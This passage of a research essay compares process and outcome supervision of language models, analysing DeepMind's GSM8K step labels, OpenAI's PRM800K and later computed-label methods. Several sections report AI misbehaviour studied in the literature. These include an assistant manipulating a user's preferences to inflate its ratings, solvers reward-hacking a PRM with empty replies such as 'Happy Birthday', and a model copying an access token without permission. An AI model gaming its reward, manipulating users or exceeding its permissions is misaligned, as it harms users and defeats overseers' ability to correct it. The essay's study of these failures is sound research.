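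Byrnes assumes that future systems will keep learning throughout their use, through a kind of reinforcement learning that he compares to the human brain's, and says that his conclusions may not hold for language models. In the aeroplane example, a model trained on millions of human documents may ask useful questions because of that training, even if no auditor can distinguish them from useless ones. In 2023 he thought the penalty might be zero or even negative for the systems of the day, and he worried that there were good counter-arguments he had not tried hard enough to find.

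Karnofsky had already conceded much of this. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment* (2022), he compares training an AI to write the code a particular person would write with training it to write whatever code achieves a goal. He guesses that people in a competitive world will get more done with the second approach, and that systems not limited to imitating a person will eventually be more powerful. But the limited systems might be enough for the work that matters most at first, such as finding and fixing security holes or researching how to make stronger systems safe. Developers could also combine them, for example by having a slow AI weigh hundreds of possibilities for a single line of code and training a fast one to imitate its choices.

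This answers Byrnes only if limited systems can do that research, which Byrnes doubts. It also requires developers to hold back from more powerful methods in the meantime, and Karnofsky said it was very hard to predict how cautious the world would be. In *Success without dignity* he called outcome-based training "abstractly more 'powerful'" and likely to be a big part of building the strongest systems. In 2023 the most capable models had received little of it, but reinforcement learning has since become routine for models such as OpenAI's.

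## DeepMind's 2022 labels on grade-school mathematics

The first thorough comparison of process and outcome supervision on a task in ordinary language used school arithmetic, a much simpler task than the product recommendations and emails that Ought and Karnofsky wrote about. In November 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained a language model with 70 billion parameters on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems whose answers are all whole numbers.

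DeepMind's 2022 scores are now out of date. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that by early 2025 researchers regarded GSM8K as "saturated" and blamed the remaining failures on errors in the answer key. The labels still matter here because the DeepMind paper also makes a safety argument for process supervision, and that argument concerns a different judgement from the one the labels record.

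### What counted as a mistake

Each labeller saw a problem, GSM8K's reference solution and a solution written by the model, and marked the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. A step counted as a major mistake if "the information expressed is incorrect" or if the solver could not get from there to the right solution "without undoing that step". Steps before the marked one counted as correct, and the marked step and everything after it counted as incorrect. If a labeller marked line 4 of a seven-line solution, lines 5 to 7 were also labelled incorrect, although nobody had judged them separately.

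The rule about incorrect information is a test of step correctness. In one problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. The model correctly calculated that he uses six a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and gave the right answer, 12. A labeller has to reject that line because it is false. But a teacher asked in advance would approve the plan of multiplying the masks per day by the number of days. Uesato and colleagues chose this example because it was especially bad. It came from a model trained only on final answers, and such training does not require the steps to make sense to a reader.

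The rule about undoing a step applies to dead ends, including some that contain nothing false. Suppose a father is 30 years older than his daughter and in five years will be three times her age. A solution that begins "Try 8 for the daughter's age" contains no false claim, but the solver must abandon the 8 to reach the correct age, 10. Read literally, the rule counts that line as a major mistake, although many teachers would endorse trial and error here. A method that nobody would endorse, such as striking out the 6s in 16/64, can also pass under the rule if the model writes down only the true result, 1/4.

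The labels record whether each step is correct and whether the solution can still succeed. Nobody asked the labellers whether they would have approved the method before seeing where it led, and they could not have judged this, because they could see the reference solution and the model's final answer. The reference influenced them in at least one task. Uesato and colleagues at first asked labellers to rewrite the mistaken step as well, but dropped this task after finding that some rewritten steps stayed too close to the reference solution, even where the model had been following a different but valid approach.

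The researchers also chose labellers in a way that suits a question with a right answer. Candidates had to find the first major mistake in at least three of four solutions on which three of the researchers already agreed, and 21 of 91 passed. The researchers later discarded the work of four labellers who agreed with the others less than 75% of the time and had usually made errors. This is sensible quality control for judgements of correctness, but if labellers were asked to endorse methods in advance, it could remove the people who would refuse a method that the researchers accept.

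After this cleaning, the training set had 1,560 solutions to 530 problems, with 9,856 step labels, or about six per solution. The researchers used only problems where the model's most common answer was wrong, because they wanted to spend a small budget on difficult ones.

### Similar answers, different working

The main experiment compared two ways of training the solver. In the outcome-based version, the model was given five worked examples, wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, trained on those that ended in the right answer, and repeated the cycle. In the process-based version, it learned to imitate the human-written solutions in GSM8K. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions to a problem and gave the most common answer.

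The outcome-based model got 23.5% of the test problems wrong, close to the process-based model's 22.3%. It needed only a final answer of one to four tokens for each problem, while the process-based model needed hundreds of tokens of human working. However, when labellers checked 200 solutions with right answers from each model, they found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of the outcome-based model's solutions and 11.4% of the process-based model's.

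The researchers did not use the step labels described above to train either of these models. The process-based model learned by imitating human solutions, so the comparison shows the value of good examples, not of labelled steps. It also doesn't show that rewarding right answers makes the reasoning worse. When the researchers then rewarded the imitation-trained model for right answers, its trace errors rose only from 11.4% to 12.1%, which was not statistically significant. They did not measure the prompted model's trace errors before its training, so some of the 19.8% may have been there from the start.

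Later work disagrees about whether rewarding right answers promotes correct reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, rewarded a small model for right answers on 40 tasks. On 19 of them, the written reasoning came to influence the answer less. A little training on good reasoning traces beforehand largely prevented this, which fits the 2022 pattern. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) concludes instead that rewarding answers does promote correct reasoning.

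Bad working can be much more common on harder problems. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, had mathematics graduates check competition solutions by two models trained on outcomes. Of 117 right answers, only 58 had sound reasoning, and none of the 13 right answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems did. Their standard was stricter, since it also counted logical gaps and unjustified conclusions as errors.

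The DeepMind team also trained a PRM on its step labels and an ORM on final answers, and used each model to choose among the 96 solutions and to supply the reward in further training. The table gives the share of test problems with a wrong answer, and the share of right answers whose solutions contain a wrong step. The range in brackets runs from the share that both labellers rejected to the share that at least one rejected.

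| How the model learned | How it chose a solution | Wrong answers | Wrong traces among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Right answers only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
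| Five examples, then ORM rewards | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Human solutions, then ORM rewards | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| Human solutions, then PRM rewards | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

The last row is the only one in which human step labels shaped the training of the solver itself. The solver proposed 96 versions of the next line, the PRM picked one, and the solver continued from it and later learned from the result. This did no better than using rewards from the ORM, which was trained without step labels. However, the comparison is not clean, because the PRM had learned from outcomes too. The researchers had so few labelled solutions that they built the PRM by slightly adjusting the finished ORM.

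### An outcome model that checked steps

The ORM reduced trace errors even though its training labels contained no information about which step was wrong. Every step in a solution got the same label, "correct" if the final answer was right and "incorrect" if it was not. Yet the ORM's predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and the kind of label it was trained on only 77% of the time.

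If a six-line solution goes wrong at line 5 and ends in a wrong answer, its outcome labels are all "incorrect", while its human labels are "correct" for the first four lines and "incorrect" for the last two. A model that judged whether the work so far looked right would match all six human labels but only two of the outcome labels. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the ORM learned to do this because recognising a correct step is easier than working out the final answer internally and comparing it with the solution's.

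Part of the gap could arise because early lines don't reveal later mistakes, so any predictor will struggle to match the outcome label there. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison on last lines only, where the whole solution is visible. The two labels then differ only when a right answer follows from faulty working, and the ORM still agreed more with the human labels. This is better evidence, though it comes from a validation set of just 162 solutions. The table also supports this finding, since choosing solutions with the ORM cut trace errors among right answers from 11.4% to 4.4%, which a model that checked only the answer could not have done.

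Uesato and colleagues warned that their result might be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, have since shown when to expect it. They trained a model to write an analysis of a solution, label each step and predict whether the answer was right, and rewarded only the prediction. Its score for finding the first wrong step rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. Older outcome-trained models that give scores without a written analysis do much worse. One scored 63.6 on grade-school problems and 34.3 on olympiad problems, so the 2022 result was partly due to GSM8K being easy.

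Fan and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much the written analysis $Z$ must reveal about the true step labels $Y$:

$$I(Z;Y \mid R) \ \ge\ H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y,R).$$

Here $R$ is what the model has computed before it starts writing, and $D$ is whether the answer is right. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about $D$ before any writing. The second is small when the model's predictions are rarely wrong. The third is the uncertainty about $D$ that remains once you know which steps are correct. In arithmetic the third term is close to zero, so a model that predicts outcomes well has to learn about the steps. For agents it can be large, because a task may fail when the agent omits a necessary action, even if every step it took was correct. Gains on agent tasks were indeed small, between 2.5 and 5.4 percentage points on average.

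### How far the labellers agreed

The paper reports two agreement figures that look contradictory. When two labellers looked for the first mistake in the training solutions, they agreed 92% of the time. When they judged whether whole traces with right answers were free of mistakes, they agreed 87% of the time. The percentages are close, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.915 in the first task and 0.34 in the second. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

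$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Two labellers will rarely agree by chance when they must pick the same line out of six or seven, but they often will when they accept or reject whole traces and nearly every trace is good. If each rejects 22 of 200 traces, and only nine of these are the same, they agree on 174 traces, or 87%. Two people who each rejected 22 at random would agree on about 80%, so kappa is 0.34. Of the 35 traces that at least one labeller rejected, both rejected about a quarter.

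Uesato and colleagues say that solutions with wrong answers often contain a clear-cut mistake, whereas faults in solutions with right answers can be subtle. They printed five randomly chosen traces that labellers had rejected despite a right answer. In one, a baker has a target of 120 crates and sells 20, 15, 12 and 18. The model adds these up to 55 instead of 65, subtracts to get a shortfall of 65, then treats the 65 as crates sold and arrives at the correct shortfall, 55. The two mistakes cancel, and the labeller was clearly right to reject the trace. In another, the labeller had objected to a blank line before the answer, and the researchers considered the trace correct. In a third, the rejected line correctly prices 60 cookies at $6, and its only visible fault is some stray decimals in the calculator notation.

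These disagreements limit what the trace error rates can show. The outcome-based model has a higher error rate than the process-based one whether a trace counts as wrong when at least one labeller rejects it (31.7% against 18.0%) or only when both do (7.9% against 4.8%), so that difference is fairly secure. But the rates for the best models, between 3.4% and 5.5%, are too close to rank. The model with the lowest rate had no traces that both labellers rejected.

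Recent studies have the same problem. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people who labelled errors in AI agents' work agreed 86.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.472. The high agreement on where a mistake begins, however, may not hold for harder material. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 85.9% of the time on whether a physics solution contained an error, but only 43.4% of the time on the exact step.

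### The argument about tampering

GSM8K could not test the paper's safety argument, because the model's only actions were lines of arithmetic. The argument concerns tampering, in which an AI interferes with the feedback that is supposed to guide it. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, gave an earlier version of the assistant that steers its users' preferences. It might get its user hooked on addictive games, which could make her easier to satisfy and so raise her ratings. She would then give good ratings to actions she "might not have endorsed initially". The standard that Kumar and colleagues want the assistant to meet is her satisfaction according to the preferences she had before any manipulation. They write the feedback that the assistant actually receives as

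$$\tilde{D}_{t+1} = c(S_{t+1}, K_t, D_{t+1}),$$

where $K_t$ is the action the user is asked about, $D_{t+1}$ is the rating she would give by that standard, and $S_{t+1}$ is the state of the world, including her state of mind, after the assistant has acted. The function $c$ describes how that state distorts her rating.

The 2022 paper's remedy for tampering is to have users rate each action separately, so that an action is not rewarded for the better ratings that follow it. Uesato and colleagues prefer this to watching for tampering and penalising it, because developers can penalise only what they detect. A system's influence on somebody's preferences is hard to measure, and decisions that look harmless individually may have a large effect together.

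Rating each action separately is not enough, though, because the distortion in the formula depends on $S_{t+1}$, the state after the action. Suppose the assistant suggests a game on Monday. If the user rates the suggestion before she has played, she can judge it by the preferences she has always had. If she rates it on Friday, when she can't put the game down, she may give the same suggestion full marks. Neither rating includes credit for anything the assistant did later in the week, but the Friday rating rewards the suggestion for changing her. The argument therefore needs a judgement that the action's results cannot influence.

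Uesato and colleagues concede that a person who evaluates steps might be "deferring to evaluations of their resulting outcomes". For the formal argument, they cite the REALab paper and *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020). The latter's method collects approval for an action chosen independently of the one the agent carries out.

The GSM8K labels did not meet this condition, since the labellers saw the whole solution and knew the right answer. This did no harm, because a line of arithmetic can't change what a labeller wants. A user who rated her assistant in the same way would see the results of its actions before judging them. Her rating would also express whether she wants the assistant to act that way, whereas the GSM8K labellers reported whether a line was true and whether the correct solution could still be reached.

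The encouraging result about the ORM does not carry over either. Uesato and colleagues expect process and outcome feedback to agree more in mathematics than elsewhere, because calculation mistakes usually make the final answer wrong. Manipulation, by contrast, may raise users' reported satisfaction. Training an ORM on those reports would then push it to score manipulative actions highly, however well it had learned to spot bad arithmetic.

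## OpenAI's PRM800K and what its labellers were asked

In May 2023, six months after DeepMind's paper, OpenAI published PRM800K, a collection of about 800,000 human labels on the steps of mathematical solutions. To earn the top label, a step had to be both true and something a sensible person might try at that point, even if it later led nowhere. The labels therefore record some advance endorsement, which DeepMind's did not, but several of OpenAI's choices in collecting and using the labels weakened that endorsement.

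Lightman and colleagues, who built the dataset, present process supervision as both more accurate and safer. Citing Ought's essay, they write that it encourages models to follow "a process endorsed by humans" and rewards good reasoning directly, where outcome supervision uses results as a proxy for good behaviour. *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), OpenAI's public announcement of the work, uses both meanings of a good step in consecutive sentences. It describes "rewarding each correct step of reasoning", then claims a safety benefit, that the model learns to reason in ways "endorsed by humans". The second claim follows from the first only if people endorse every correct step.

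### The instructions

The problems came from MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems graded from level 1 to 5. A version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions, one step to a line, and labellers rated each step as positive, neutral or negative. In the instructions for the main phase, OpenAI called these ratings Great, Okay and Bad.

| Rating | Definition in the paper | Instructions to labellers |
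|---|---|---|
| Positive (+1, Great) | Correct and reasonable | Correct, quick to verify, appropriate in context and insightful |
| Neutral (0, Okay) | Ambiguous, for example subtly misleading, or a poor suggestion that is technically valid | Correct and reasonable, but redundant, stalling or of no value |
| Negative (−1, Bad) | Incorrect or unreasonable | Wrong, hard to verify, off topic, unreasonable for this problem, or an obvious dead end |

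In an appendix, Lightman and colleagues define the labels slightly differently. A neutral step is appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to verify, and a positive step is all of these and also makes progress. Every version of the definitions includes correctness along with other criteria.

"Quick to verify" meant that a labeller could check the step in about 30 seconds or less. She could use a calculator or look up a theorem, but if she felt she needed pencil and paper, she was to rate the step Bad because the model had not explained it well enough. A correct step could therefore get −1. Karnofsky's auditors would similarly reject a good action if they could not follow the case for it.

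An insightful step was one that a smart person might reasonably try. It could be rated Great even if it went in the wrong direction, as long as this was not immediately obvious. OpenAI told labellers it wanted to teach the AI to recover from attempts that don't work out. DeepMind's rule against steps that the solver must later undo was stricter. A labeller who took it literally would reject "Try 8 for the daughter's age" in a problem whose answer is 10. Under OpenAI's rules, the same step could be rated Great, because trying a small number is a sensible way to begin.

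The instructions also made the rating depend on what a step contributes. Suppose the problem is to find the last digit of $2^{10000}$, and the model starts listing powers of 2 (2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and so on). The first few lines are Great because they help to reveal that the last digits repeat in the cycle 2, 4, 8, 6. Somewhere between $2^6$ and $2^{10}$, the labeller should switch to Okay. The lines are still correct, but a reasonable person would by then have stopped listing powers and looked for the pattern.

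Judgements like these are about the method, and a labeller can make them without knowing where it leads, so they are a partial form of advance endorsement. The endorsement is partial because the labellers considered only what makes a good next line in a solution. Nobody asked them whether they would want an AI to work this way when its actions affect other people. A labeller who applied the same rules to GPT-5.6 Sol's copying of an access token could ask whether the step was sensible and likely to help, but the rules would give her no reason to ask whether the model had permission.

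Final answers had different rules. Suppose a model has to solve $x^2 + x = 0$. It rewrites the equation as $x(x+1) = 0$, remarks that if $x$ is not 0 then $x + 1 = 0$, and answers $x = -1$. The rewriting is Great, and the remark is Great or perhaps Okay. Although $-1$ does solve the equation, the labeller rates the answer Bad because it is incomplete. The model never dealt with the case $x = 0$, which is also a solution.

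OpenAI screened its labellers with a set of 30 problems. In each later round, it gave all of them some solutions that its own team had already labelled, to check that their labels matched. This check works well for arithmetic but is a less natural test of whether a step is insightful. OpenAI conceded this in its instructions by telling labellers to use their own judgement between Great and Okay and not to worry about being completely systematic.

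### The greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000

One solution in the dataset shows how these rules worked in practice. The problem asks for the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20. A solver can factor both numbers into primes and take the lower power of each prime they share. Since $200{,}000 = 2^6 \times 5^5$, and 20! contains $2^{18}$ and $5^4$, the answer is $2^6 \times 5^4 = 40{,}000$.

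The model's solution has 16 steps. The first restates the question, and the labeller rated it 0. The second proposes factoring both numbers into primes and looking for the common ones. This method solves the problem, and the labeller also rated it 0. In the third step, the model wrote that $200{,}000 = 2^5 \times 10^4 = 2^9 \times 5^4$, which is false because $2^5 \times 10^4$ is 320,000. The labeller rated this step −1.

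A rating of 0 thus covers both a step that only repeats the question and a step that proposes the right method, factoring. The instructions would have allowed a higher rating for the second step because it sets a direction for the solution, but the labeller may have thought the method too obvious to count as insight. Since both steps have the same rating, the ratings don't show approval of the method.

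After the −1, the labeller rated four alternatives that the model had written for the third step. One was "I can use a factor tree to find the prime factors of 200,000", which got 0. (A factor tree splits a number into smaller and smaller factors until only primes remain.) Another made the same proposal and carried it out with the same false factorisation as before, and got −1. Both use the same method, so their ratings differ only because of the arithmetic. The other two were true remarks about the factors of 20!, and each got 0.

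The labeller rated none of the 13 remaining steps of the original solution, 11 of which are correct. The correct steps include a neat way to find the power of 2 in 20! by counting the multiples of 2, 4, 8 and 16 up to 20 and adding the counts: $10 + 5 + 2 + 1 = 18$. A teacher would probably praise this more than anything else in the solution. The model then combined its correct factors of 20! with its wrong factors of 200,000 and answered 320,000. The labeller spent about four and a half minutes on the solution.

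### Which solutions labellers saw, and what they knew

OpenAI collected labels in two phases. In the first, which supplied about 5% of the data, labellers chose among several possible next steps and could write their own if all of them were bad. About 85% of these solutions ended correctly, but the work was slow and repetitive. In the second phase, labellers went through complete solutions the model had already written, stopping at the first bad step. In total, labellers produced 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. Removing the quality checks and the tasks that labellers could not finish left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

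Labellers could see the correct final answer to each problem, which Lightman and colleagues thought would help them resolve their own misunderstandings. The reference solution was withheld to avoid biasing labellers towards one path. This was sensible, because some of DeepMind's labellers had stayed too close to theirs. But knowing the answer still makes it harder to judge an approach in advance. Suppose the model, asked for the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000, had proposed to compare how many zeros each number ends in. This gives 10,000, which is a common factor but not the greatest. A labeller who knows that the answer is 40,000 can see at once that counting zeros will not be enough. Without the answer, the labeller would have to decide whether counting zeros is a reasonable thing to try, which is the judgement that advance endorsement requires. People also often judge a decision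 more harshly when they know that it failed.

Lightman and colleagues had labelling stop at the first bad step partly to keep the cost down and partly to make a fair comparison with outcome supervision, since labels after the first mistake would have given process supervision even more of an information advantage. As a result, the data contain few judgements of what a model should do after it has made a mistake. The labels can cover a whole solution in which a model tries a sensible approach, sees that it fails and changes course, but if the model makes an arithmetic slip in line 3 and catches it in line 6, the labels stop at line 3. The instructions did allow a Great rating for a step that pointed out an earlier mistake, but a labeller would normally reach such a step only if she had missed the mistake.

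The choice of solutions matters more. Before each of ten rounds in the second phase, the researchers retrained their PRM on the latest labels. They used it to rank new solutions and sent labellers those that scored highly but had wrong final answers. These "convincing wrong-answer solutions", as Lightman and colleagues call them, are valuable because the PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each. In a smaller experiment, the researchers estimated that choosing solutions in a similar way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing them at random.

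As a result, only 13.2% of the solutions in the second phase reached the correct answer. These were included mainly because the researchers added them by hand or the automatic grader made a mistake. Solutions that reach the right answer by a method people would reject must therefore be rare in PRM800K, yet judging the method matters most for these solutions. When the final answer is wrong, something in the solution is false, invalid or missing, so a labeller who checked only correctness would also reject it, though perhaps at a different step. When the answer is right but the method is bad, that labeller is more likely to disagree with one who judged the method.

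Such solutions would not have been hard to find. For *ProcessBench* (2024), a test of how well models find the first error in a solution, human annotators checked solutions with right answers. They found errors in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems, 18.8% of those to problems from MATH, and 32.2% and 51.8% of those to two collections of olympiad-level problems. The annotators were looking for errors, so they would not have counted correct but unreasonable methods, and people could refuse to endorse more solutions than these figures include.

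The ratings also don't record why a labeller rejected a step. A false equation, a correct calculation that the labeller could not check in 30 seconds, and a plan that makes no sense for the problem all get −1. If OpenAI had asked for a separate rating of each criterion, researchers could compare steps that labellers judged false with those they judged true but unreasonable. A PRM trained on the existing ratings learns to predict a mixture of the two judgements.

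### Counting neutral steps as good

The PRM learned to predict the probability of each rating for every step. To compare whole solutions, the researchers had to turn those probabilities into one score. They multiplied the scores of the steps, and had to decide whether a neutral step should count as good or bad. If $p_t^{+}$ and $p_t^{0}$ are the probabilities that step $t$ would get a positive or a neutral rating, the rule they chose was

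$$\text{score} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \left(p_t^{+} + p_t^{0}\right),$$

which is the PRM's estimate of the chance that no step would be rated Bad. Lightman and colleagues describe it as the probability that every step is correct. Given the instructions, that is not quite accurate, because a labeller could rate a correct step Bad.

For instance, suppose the PRM gives the proposal to factor both numbers probabilities of 25% for a positive rating, 73% for neutral and 2% for negative. Under the chosen rule, the step multiplies the solution's score by 0.98. If neutral counted as bad, it would multiply the score by 0.25, and two such steps would reduce a flawless solution's score to about 0.06.

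Lightman and colleagues tried both ways of counting neutral steps, and scoring a solution by its worst step instead of by the product. The table gives the share of 500 test problems for which the highest-scoring solution had the right answer.

| | Product of all steps | Worst step |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral counts as positive | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Neutral counts as negative | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The best and worst of these differ by four problems out of 500, so the choice hardly matters for finding right answers. This may be because most solutions to a problem open with similar remarks, so a penalty for those remarks would affect most solutions about equally.

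But the choice changes what the score means. Much of the advance endorsement in PRM800K is in the difference between Great and Okay, where labellers say whether a step is worth taking. The chosen rule discards this difference. Endorsement then only counts against steps that are unreasonable or too hard to check, and the score no longer favours a step that people would recommend over one they would merely tolerate.

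### What the reward model achieved

For the main test, Lightman and colleagues had the solver write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems kept out of training. Each reward model then picked one solution per problem, and a program checked its final answer. They reported that the PRM's choices were right 78.2% of the time and the ORM's 72.4%, while choosing the most common answer was right 69.6% of the time. The PRM's lead grew as the number of solutions increased, which suggests that it was less likely to pick a convincing but wrong solution.

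DeepMind had found little difference between its reward models. OpenAI used a more capable model, many more labels and harder problems, and any of these could explain why its result was different. OpenAI also trained its two reward models on different data, which makes them harder to compare. The ORM learned from 100 randomly chosen solutions per problem. This training set was about ten times as large as PRM800K and shared no solutions with it. Lightman and colleagues made each model as good as they could and acknowledge that the training sets are not directly comparable.

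Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which their large process reward model (PRM), instead of human labellers, judged solutions written by a model pretrained with roughly 200 times less compute. They trained several small reward models on the same solutions. The models trained on step labels did best at every amount of data. Among those trained on a single verdict per solution, the ones that used the large PRM's verdicts did better than the ones that used a check of the final answer. The researchers explain that the large PRM gives better supervision on solutions that reach the right answer by incorrect reasoning. Judging steps therefore helps partly by catching bad reasoning behind right answers and partly by showing where the mistake is. Neither benefit requires judging whether the method was a good one to try.

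The PRM also did well outside its training problems. On 234 questions from recent exams in calculus, chemistry and physics and from mathematics competitions, the solutions it chose were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for the most common answer. In calculus, chemistry and physics, the ORM did worse than taking the most common answer.

Lightman and colleagues graded the PRM's chosen solutions automatically and by final answer alone, so in all of these figures a solution with a right answer and a bad argument counts as a success. The figures are good evidence that step labels help a reward model find correct solutions, but they do not show whether a person would endorse the reasoning in those solutions. DeepMind had paid people to check how often right answers came with faulty working.

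This affects OpenAI's claim about the "alignment tax", the loss of performance that developers may have to accept in return for a safer method. Companies under pressure to release the most capable model may skip safety methods that reduce performance. OpenAI reports that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, at least in mathematics, because it improves performance. The experiments support the performance claim, but OpenAI assumes the method is safer, based on the argument that people endorse the steps.

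### Training a solver on the labels

The larger gap in the evidence is that OpenAI never used reinforcement learning to train a solver on these labels, a step that Lightman and colleagues call a natural next one. They trained the solver on mathematical text and then on solutions that had reached the right answer, mainly to teach it to put one step on each line. They used the labels to train a separate reward model that chose among the solver's solutions, so the labels did not change what the solver wrote. The announcement describes process supervision as directly training a model to produce reasoning that people endorse, but OpenAI had not done that in these experiments.

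Choosing among 1,860 solutions exposes some of the judge's weaknesses, since an unusual solution may get a high score by mistake. Reinforcement learning exposes them far more. Each time the judge scores a solution too highly, the solver becomes more likely to write similar text in its next attempt, and it may eventually write kinds of text that no labeller ever saw.

Other researchers later used PRM800K to train solvers in this way. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on problems of levels 1 to 3 and used them to improve solvers on levels 4 and 5. They found, in experiments with PRM800K labels and with automatically generated ones, that human supervision of easy tasks could help with tasks too hard for people to supervise. Like OpenAI, they measured accuracy, and one solver with 7 billion parameters reached 34.0% on the same 500 test problems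 that OpenAI had used.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, found larger gains and then a collapse. They trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it as the only reward for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The model's average score on five benchmarks rose from 39.5 to 49.3, slightly above the 48.3 achieved when the reward depended only on correct answers. But after about 270 training steps, accuracy fell sharply while the PRM's scores rose. The same thing happened in every experiment that relied on the PRM alone. The models had learned to give empty or irrelevant replies, such as "Thank you" and "Happy Birthday", that the PRM scored highly.

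How training combines the rewards for separate steps affects how soon reward hacking begins. Suppose one reply makes ten true remarks about how to approach a problem, each worth 0.9, and another solves it in four lines worth 0.95 each. If training adds up the rewards, the remarks earn 9.0 and the solution earns 3.8. Cheng and colleagues observed this kind of failure. Their models learned to discuss a problem without solving it, and training collapsed after 25 training steps. They avoided this failure by using the lowest step reward instead, which in this example gives 0.9 for the remarks and 0.95 for the solution. That delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it.

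Cheng and colleagues blame the empty replies on the design of the PRM, which reads from left to right and so scores each step without information about whether anything follows. Gadetsky and colleagues have evidence that the labels matter too. They trained one PRM on the human labels in PRM800K and another on the same solutions, using a language model's own estimates of where the first error was instead of human labels. With the human-label PRM as the reward, every solver they tried ended up giving empty or near-empty replies, some within 50 rounds of training. Adding a reward for right answers on a tenth of the problems did not prevent this, although it had worked for Cheng and colleagues. With the other PRM, two of the three solvers finished training without any sign of reward hacking, while the third learned to write one correct opening step and stop.

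The two PRMs differed in both their labels and their training procedure. To find out which difference mattered, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third PRM with the first one's procedure, but replaced the human labels with labels produced by the second. With this PRM, the solver no longer gave empty replies, but it still exploited the reward by putting its entire solution into one long step. Gadetsky and colleagues conclude that the type of reward hacking depends mainly on the pattern of the labels, though they have not identified which feature of the human labels is responsible.

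OpenAI's rules may partly explain this. OpenAI told labellers to rate encouragement such as "Good job!" as Okay, since it does no harm, and its scoring rule counts an Okay step as good. Polite remarks therefore barely lower a solution's score, whereas every line of real mathematics could contain a mistake. But this can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI also told labellers to rate off-topic text as Bad, and they would presumably have rejected "Happy Birthday" as an answer to an algebra problem.

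Like DeepMind's experiments, these could not test the safety argument that Lightman and colleagues took from Ought, because the solvers only wrote mathematics. They do show that training a solver with a PRM can produce replies that no labeller would endorse, even when people supplied all the labels used to train the PRM.

The solver that stopped after one step had been asked for the sum of the values of $n$ for which $|2n - 7| = 3$. Its whole reply was that there are two cases, $2n - 7 = 3$ and $2n - 7 = -3$. (The values are 5 and 2, so the sum is 7.) The PRM trained without human labels gave this reply 0.99. A human labeller would probably have rated the line Great too, because it is correct, easy to check and the natural way to begin. If asked beforehand whether the solver should stop there, she would have said no. But the decision to stop is not a line of the solution, so neither a correctness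 label nor an endorsement of the line would penalise it.

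## Labels made by sampling, proof checkers and AI judges

OpenAI's labellers produced more than a million ratings for PRM800K, and few other groups could pay for that much human work. Most later datasets compute their step labels instead. A model finishes the solution from that step many times and the label depends on how often it succeeds, a program checks a formal version of the step, or another AI reads the step and marks it. These methods are far cheaper, but their labels don't record whether a person thought a step was worth trying, as PRM800K's did, if imperfectly.

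### Finishing the solution eight times

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. They took the idea from Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to judge a position by playing on from it many times. They argued that the purpose of reasoning is to reach a well-founded result, so a step that can lead to one is good.

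To label step $i$, a model called the completer reads the problem and the solution up to that step, then writes $N$ different continuations, which end in answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$. If $a^*$ is the right answer, the hard label is

$$y_i^{\text{hard}} = 1 \text{ if } a_j = a^* \text{ for at least one } j, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise,}$$

and the soft label is the share of continuations that succeed,

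$$y_i^{\text{soft}} = \frac{\text{number of } j \text{ with } a_j = a^*}{N}.$$

The soft label is the success estimate, and the hard label shows only whether that estimate is above zero. Wang and colleagues used eight continuations per step and labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. They labelled 160 steps by hand as a check, and nobody read the rest.

Suppose the problem is to find the smallest value of $a^2 + b^2 + c^2$ when $a + b + c = 6$. One solution begins: "The problem treats a, b and c alike, so the minimum must occur where they are equal." The minimum does occur there, but the reason is invalid. The same reasoning would make $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ the smallest product of three non-negative numbers that add up to 6, but $0 \times 3 \times 3 = 0$ is smaller. Another solution substitutes $c = 6 - a - b$ and sets out to minimise the resulting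 expression. This is sound, but it leaves more algebra to get wrong. Eight continuations from each step might go as follows.

| Step | Continuations that reach 12 | Soft label | Hard label | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "By symmetry, a = b = c" | 8 of 8 | 1.0 | 1 | No |
| Substitute c = 6 − a − b | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | 1 | Yes |

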